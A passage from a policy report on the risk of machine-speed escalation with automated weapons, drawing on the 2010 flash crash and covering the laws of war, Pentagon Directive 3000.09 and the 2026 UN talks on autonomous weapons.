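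These studies test which strategy a model chooses after reading a description of a crisis, and none tests a response within a second. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn. At an assumed 50 words a second, each player's turn would take about 24 seconds, long enough for a supersonic missile to fly 19 kilometres. A turret or a ship's gun uses much simpler rules and has no option to negotiate or use nuclear weapons.

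The studies are more relevant to the hours after a clash, when a government might ask a language model what to do next. They give good reason for caution about doing so, because a model whose advice changes with the language or the deadline is a poor adviser in a crisis, whether its average answer is aggressive or mild.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, unlike in the games, real machines react to each other faster than people can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, the market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

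The account of the crash begins with a fund company that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts to protect itself against falling prices. The value of these agreements follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program began to sell the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
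| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast automated traders, which had bought some of the contracts, began to sell too. The price fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast traders passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stopped trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise |
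| By about 3:00 | Most shares were again trading at sensible prices |

The selling program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the fast traders passed contracts among themselves, the volume rose, so the program sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed what it had already sold. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, and this one took about 20 minutes. No programmer had intended a crash, but the programs' rules, each reasonable in a calm market, together drove the price down. The fear of a flash war is that automated weapons could escalate a conflict through the same kind of interaction.

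Some people dispute the regulators' emphasis on the fund company. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that day, intending to cancel them before anyone could accept them. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, called spoofing, which resembles the military use of decoys. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

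According to the regulators' account, selling pressure on the futures contract eased during the five-second pause and buyers returned, which suggests that the pause ended the crash in that market. But this happened once, and nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause. The pause also applied only to the futures market. Individual shares continued to fall, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

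### Crashes that last less than a second

Smaller events of this kind may be common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), by the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues, reports 18,520 sudden falls and rises in American share prices from 2006 to early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. In each case, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction within 1.5 seconds and changed by more than 0.8 per cent.

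They also found that events became much more frequent at the shortest durations, below roughly 0.65 seconds for falls and 0.95 seconds for rises. They took this as a sign that people drop out at that speed, leaving only machines to interact. This is reasonable, but share prices do not show who traded. In a paper, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attribute many of these small crashes to one type of order, which sweeps through several exchanges at once and uses up the available offers. If they are right, many of the events involve one large order in a thin market rather than a chain of machines reacting to each other.

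Both sides of the argument about weapons can cite these figures. Market events too fast for people to react to happened every day, so they are hard to dismiss as fantasy. Yet almost all of them ended without intervention, and most investors didn't notice. Markets have a natural brake, because buyers step in when a share becomes absurdly cheap. An exchange of fire has no equivalent brake, although guns do run out of ammunition and targets.

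### Could weapons have a pause?

After 2010, American regulators extended automatic trading pauses to individual shares. They also revised the rules for the whole market, so that a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A pause gives people time to find out whether bad news or a faulty program caused the fall, and it lets new buyers arrive. A computer can start the pause by detecting that prices have moved too far, without identifying the cause.

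An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. It stops buyers and sellers at the same moment, so nobody loses by obeying. Two hostile armies have no shared system that can stop them both at once, and whichever stops first may be hit while it is holding fire. Governments could agree on limits in advance, but nobody could enforce them within five seconds. The exchanges were also able to cancel the penny trades afterwards, whereas deaths can't be reversed.

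The comparison with markets overstates the risk from weapons in one respect, though. During the 2010 crash, many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices looked wrong. Each firm was being careful, but together their pauses removed buyers the market needed and made the fall worse. In a firefight, pausing a gun reduces the number of shots the other side might answer. In the chain model with 1.2 replies to each shot, if one side's guns stopped automatically after 2.5 seconds, the expected total after 10 seconds would fall from 225 shots to between 10 and 13.

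An army could therefore limit escalation without its enemy's cooperation by programming its guns to stop returning fire after a fixed number of shots until a person restarts them. But in a real attack, the enemy might keep attacking during the pause, or even provoke it deliberately, so the army would want crews or other weapons ready to take over.

Such a pause suits return fire much better than interception. Delaying a ship's last line of defensive gunfire by five seconds could lose the ship, and it would do little to prevent escalation, since interceptions rarely provoke retaliation.

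A badly chosen limit can cause trouble. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. The halts had twice closed the market early, and the regulator concluded that investors had rushed to sell before the next one. Similarly, commanders who know their guns will stop after ten shots may want to make those ten as destructive as possible.

### How directly each source bears on machine-speed escalation

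The table puts the most direct evidence first.

| Source | What reacted to what | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market crashes | Real programs to each other | Milliseconds to minutes | No weapons, and a referee in charge |
| RAND's game | Players' forces on autonomous settings | Fast, but only in the game | One exploratory game |
| The CNAS and Hoover game | Experts to a crisis with uncrewed forces | Human discussion | Supported safety rules, did not measure escalation |
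| Lin-Greenberg's games | Officers to one lost aircraft | 30 minutes | No automatic reply |
| Language-model crises | Models to written descriptions | One turn at a time | Strategic choices, sensitive to the set-up |

The order is debatable. Market crashes come first because they are the only entry in which fast feedback really happened, but they do not show how often weapons would behave the same way. A reader more interested in whether a clash becomes a war could reasonably put Lin-Greenberg's games first, since they are the best evidence here about how officers respond to a loss. The 380,000 answers from language models do not move up the list because of their number, since they describe a different kind of decision.

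An army could test for escalation more directly by connecting two copies of its own turret software in a simulation, feeding one a false alarm and counting how many shots each shot provokes. The chain model depends on this number. A result above 1 would be a strong reason not to put the turret on a border with return fire set to automatic, but a low result would be only mildly reassuring because the test could not include the enemy's secret software.

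## Law and policy texts: what human judgement means when there is no time

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum reaction time and does not explicitly require a person to approve every shot. It places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. If a weapon fires too fast for them to think during the engagement, they have to think before they switch it on. Whether a weapon that reacts in under a second can be lawful therefore depends largely on how much they can know beforehand.

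The main duties are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The Lieber Institute's second article on counterfire (return fire against enemy artillery) explains them using the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. The United States has not ratified the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most other countries have joined, but the treaty's basic duties are much the same.

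### Distinction

Soldiers may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An incoming missile is a military objective with nobody aboard, so a gun that only shot at missiles would satisfy this rule however fast it reacted. But weapons can misidentify targets. An honest mistake does not by itself break the law if soldiers assessed the available information in good faith, which includes considering what they could reasonably have known. A crew that leaves a long-range missile system in automatic mode under a busy air route, knowing that it sometimes mistakes descending jets for missiles, would struggle to meet that standard.

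Whether return fire hits a lawful target depends on what is there when the shot lands. An enemy artillery piece is always a military objective, but it can move away, and its old position may then no longer be one. A sniper is a lawful target while he is fighting, but not once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to continue. The acoustic detectors described earlier measure where a shot came from, but they cannot detect that the shooter is surrendering.

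### Proportionality

An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This test differs from the sum in the first section because the law sets no exchange rate between a civilian's life and an undamaged radar, so somebody has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

For interception over land, the expected harm comes mainly from debris and from rounds that miss, and a commander can estimate it before an attack. As an invented example, suppose each burst drops two live rounds on a city, and each round has a one in 1,000 chance of hurting someone. A hundred bursts would then hurt 0.2 people on average. The real figures would probably change little from one burst to the next, so the commander's judgement would still hold during the attack unless, for example, a festival had filled the streets.

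The harm from return fire depends on who is near the shooter, which can change within a minute. A commander could assume the worst and forbid automatic fire into any building or street. A machine with a good map could follow that rule, but it would not fire at most of the places snipers shoot from in a town.

### Precautions

Soldiers must also take feasible precautions to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. The manual's examples include checking how reliable the information is, comparing the location with a list of protected sites, looking at the target through a camera and confirming it again during the attack. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. According to the Lieber Institute's article, soldiers responding to artillery fire may take fewer precautions than soldiers planning a strike, as long as they act in good faith.

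This supports fast interception. A missile six seconds away leaves crews no time to look anything up, but they can take the most useful precautions earlier, by loading the right identification codes or keeping helicopters out of the line of fire. When a turret returns fire, the shortage of time may be the army's own choice. The first bullet has already arrived, and an operator who waited ten seconds could look at the picture. The danger of a second shot may justify skipping that look, but the turret's ability to fire sooner does not.

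Lawyers disagree about whether anyone has to exercise judgement at the moment of firing. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, a law journal article, examines the argument that selecting and attacking targets requires human judgement. The answer depends largely on what counts as the attack. If each burst is an attack, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode carries out attacks that nobody has judged individually. If the attack is the decision to switch the gun on for the night, a person has judged it, though their information becomes more outdated as the night goes on.

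### What an artillery commander can settle beforehand

Captain Megan Ezekannagha, the artillery officer and law student who wrote the Lieber Institute's analysis, applies these duties to Maven and ASTARTE, which appeared in the section on calculations, and to TITAN, a ground station that combines sensor data and intelligence into recommended targets. None of these three software systems fires a weapon, but her analysis is still useful for faster weapons because it separates what staff can put into the software from what they can only learn at the time.

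| Question | What people can settle beforehand | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a lawful target? | Enemy artillery qualifies | Whether the launcher is still there |
| Is the place protected? | A list of sites not to strike | Whether the list is still accurate |
| How much force? | Guidance for each type of target | Whether to change the recommended fire |
| How much civilian harm? | The method and limits for estimating it | Who is nearby now |
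| Who decides? | Which officers may approve | Whether a qualified officer is at the controls |

She warns that the legal risk is greatest when a commander accepts a recommendation as if the software had already settled proportionality. The operator must therefore be able to edit or override the recommended fire. If he cannot, she argues, the system is in effect making the legal decision, even if a person formally authorises it. By this standard, the single button press on an automatic turret counts as human judgement only if the operator can also refuse or change the target.

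Much of Ezekannagha's advice concerns maintenance. She says units should check the system's data on a schedule, name a responsible person at each level, decide who may change the limits in the software, and train people to notice when the inputs look wrong. The Tornado shootdown, which involved overly broad missile criteria and missing identification codes, shows why this matters. She writes that neglecting such maintenance can make violations systematic even if every commander acts in good faith.

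Better equipment may also raise the standard commanders must meet. She asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use a tool designed to reduce uncertainty has assessed the available information in good faith. If not, an army with a camera that shows who is at the window will find it harder to justify firing on sound alone.

When a turret returns fire within a second, the questions in the right-hand column are either answered by software or left unanswered. The answers may hardly change for days in an evacuated strip of desert, but in a street of houses they largely determine whether the shot is lawful.

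### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Tan notes that in 2016 the American mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The same phrase can therefore cover both a ship's gun and a drone over a city, but its vagueness also means that critics can rarely prove a weapon falls short of it.

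Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. Its controls must clearly show what the weapon will do and what the operator has to do, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

New autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development, and a similar group must approve them before fielding. This includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so automatic return fire would need approval even if crews normally left it off. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires another review.

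However, the review is not a ban. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a law that requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers issued under the directive.

### The exemption for local defence

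Many of the weapons in the earlier sections do not need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack uses more missiles or drones than the defence can easily handle. The exemption covers the defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in or on them, and a separate clause covers uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

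The Phalanx and C-RAM fit this description well when they fire at missiles, rockets and mortar bombs. Trophy is a harder case because a tank crew has no time to stop an individual shot. It counts as operator-supervised only if the crew's ability to prevent the next shot is enough.

Automatic return fire at a sniper falls outside the exemption because its target is a person. Return fire at a rocket launcher targets equipment, but it probably falls outside too, since hitting the launcher does not intercept the rocket. An army might argue that hitting the launcher prevents the rest of the salvo. Accepting this would extend the exemption to weapons that kill launcher crews, which seems to go beyond defence against the incoming rocket.

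The exemption removes only the senior review. Testing, legal review and the general requirement for human judgement still apply, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon in other ways without specific approval. For example, if the Marines' Bullfrog turret had an automatic mode exempted for use against drones, they would need specific approval to use that mode against people on the ground.

The policy does not specify how many seconds count as "time-critical", so it does not settle whether a subsonic missile detected 100 seconds away qualifies. The category "materiel" is also a weak point, because a crewed aircraft is equipment with people inside. If a crew or computer mistakes an airliner for a missile, the category does not protect the passengers.

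### What changed in 2026

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the White House memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive to 5 June 2026, so the 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated text seems to have become public by late November, although the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 version remains the latest published statement of the policy.

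The White House memorandum also requires a yearly review. It calls on the military to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

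CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor readings and chooses targets, as well as the weapon that fires. This would matter for a system like CROSSHAIRS, in which one vehicle located the shooter and another aimed the gun. A review of only the second vehicle would miss the part most likely to get the shooter's location wrong.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the directive's main requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safes that restore manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the figures missing from accident reports, including how often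 people catch a machine's mistake. But the office responsible for realistic testing faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still described the final defence bill as pending.

The Pentagon is shortening its reviews of anti-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an order of 28 September sets a target of 10 days for legal reviews, starting when the lawyers have the information they need. The order also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. These changes are reasonable, since an unprotected base can lose people while officials wait for signatures. But if most of the legal judgement has to happen before a fast weapon fires, a shorter review leaves less time for it. The order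 does not change the rules on how troops use the weapons.

### Ban, restrict or rely on existing law

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that directly target people. For other autonomous weapons, it has since 2021 suggested limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and requiring human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. Under this proposal, navies could keep using the Phalanx against missiles, but an army could not build a turret that automatically fires back at a sniper. Return fire at a mortar would be disputed, because the weapon aims at the tube but the mortar's crew stands beside it.

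According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position and would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The UN human rights office also raises concerns about who would be accountable for an unlawful killing and about criminals or armed groups obtaining such weapons.

About 100 countries want binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua lists Ukraine, which defends its capital with robotic turrets, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. This suggests that a country using such turrets need not see rules on autonomous weapons as a threat to its air defence.

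The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules. States opposed to such rules generally argue that existing law already applies to every weapon, that automation can spare civilians by making fire more accurate, and that a treaty written too early could forbid useful defences. They are right that existing law covers these weapons. But it does not specify how long a gun may stay in automatic mode or how much an operator must know, so two armies could set very different standards while both claimed to comply.

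A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a turret fires only when someone presses a button. A ban on weapons that can fire without a human command would be somewhat easier to check than a rule about how they are used, but it would also cover ship guns that most countries want to keep. The proposed ban on automatically targeting people avoids part of this trade-off, because few armies now depend on weapons that do so.

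### The review conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Before the conference, a UN group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context, a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

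The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November after a night of bargaining. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted finished by the end of 2026.

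Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. According to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the Swiss chair expected the new mandate to help separate weapons that should be banned from those that states could permit under regulation. Human Rights Watch saw the outcome only as a delay. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. About 100 states pressed for binding rules in Geneva. The committee vote may have drawn more support because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little.

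The mandate is a real step because, after more than ten years of discussion, the members have agreed to write something. But the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, and none of the states that objected has promised to accept a binding text. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Governments negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) this way. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the main producers of autonomous weapons would probably not join it, just as the United States and Russia did not join those two.

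### Limits an army could set now

Commanders do not have to wait for a treaty to limit their own weapons. Each limit prevents some mistakes and gives up some protection.

| Limit | Mistake it helps to prevent | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only within a set area | Hitting traffic or people outside it | Defence against attacks from outside the area |
| End automatic mode after a set time | Firing on outdated assumptions | Cover if nobody renews it |
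| Fire only at munitions and drones | Deliberately targeting people | Automatic defence against crewed boats and aircraft |
| Stop after a set number of engagements | Repeating the same error | Defence against a saturation attack |
| Hold fire when unsure | Firing at an unclear object | Interception of disguised or badly tracked weapons |
| Intercept but do not return fire | Hitting bystanders and provoking a reply | Stopping an attacker who keeps shooting |
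| Provide a way to switch off | Further wrong shots | All protection while the weapon is off |

A limit on target type is only as reliable as the machine's identification of targets. If the computer mistakes an airliner for a missile, a rule that it may fire only at missiles will not prevent the shot. A limit on area would still protect an airliner outside that area, because it depends on position, which radar measures well. The two limits are therefore worth combining.

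Time limits address a different problem, that a sound judgement goes out of date. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting them one by one. The same problem arises with a defensive gun. Suppose an unannounced friendly aircraft enters the gun's area once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one arrival is about 10 per cent during a one-hour authorisation and 70 per cent during a 12-hour one. Renewing the authorisation every hour helps only if the officer checks the airspace each time, and a tired crew may forget to renew it just before an attack.

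White suggested holding fire by default when unsure, but this gives an enemy a reason to look ambiguous. The enemy might fly a drone slowly along a civilian route, or jam the gun's sensors to make identification less certain. Commanders should therefore choose the setting deliberately for each situation and record who chose it.

A person has to notice a mistake before using an off switch, so with a fast gun the switch mainly prevents a second engagement. The White House memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable military AI, so the crew or their commanders would have to control the switch, not the manufacturer.

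Giving up automatic return fire probably sacrifices less protection than it seems. Suppose a mortar crew fires a bomb every five seconds for a minute, and the defender's interceptors stop 80 per cent of them. With no return fire, 2.4 of the 12 bombs get through on average. If automatic return fire silences the crew 20 seconds after the first bomb, only four bombs are fired and 0.8 get through. If a person takes ten seconds longer to approve it, six are fired and 1.2 get through. Here, return fire with human approval provides three quarters of the benefit of automatic return fire and gives someone time to check what is beside the mortar. Human approval would compare less well if the interceptors worked badly or the crew left after 20 seconds.

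### Incident agreements and hotlines

Rival armies can also agree in advance on rules for encounters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and their navies met regularly to discuss incidents. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Neighbours with turrets on a border could agree, for example, to keep the turrets from turning towards each other's posts, or to keep drones a certain distance away. That would remove some of the events that might make a turret fire.

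Such an agreement does not require the two sides to trust each other's software, because each can see where the other's guns point. Other promises are harder to make. For example, a country that announced when its automatic mode was off would also show attackers when to strike.

If leaders need five minutes to reach each other by hotline, two turrets that return fire every half second could exchange 600 shots in that time. Only measures already built into the weapons, such as the automatic pause described earlier, could interrupt such an exchange.

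But the next exchange may be hours or days away. In the chain model from the section on strategic theory, 1,000 weapons produced an average of 0.01 false engagements a day. If both armies raise their readiness after a first clash and the rate becomes ten times higher, the chance of another false engagement within three days is about 26 per cent. If the leaders use the hotline to agree that return fire will need human approval until investigators have finished, a new false alarm can start another chain only if a person approves the return fire.

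Both sides would need evidence to show each other, because a government that calls a shot an accident may be lying. The target-selection records that the Senate draft would require could support an honest explanation, but they could also reveal to an enemy what makes the weapon fire. The governments might share only the time, place and number of shots, or let a neutral state examine the full records.

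States with hotlines also have to be willing to use them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had military hotlines, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, and India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. Nobody was killed, and Pakistan did not fire back.
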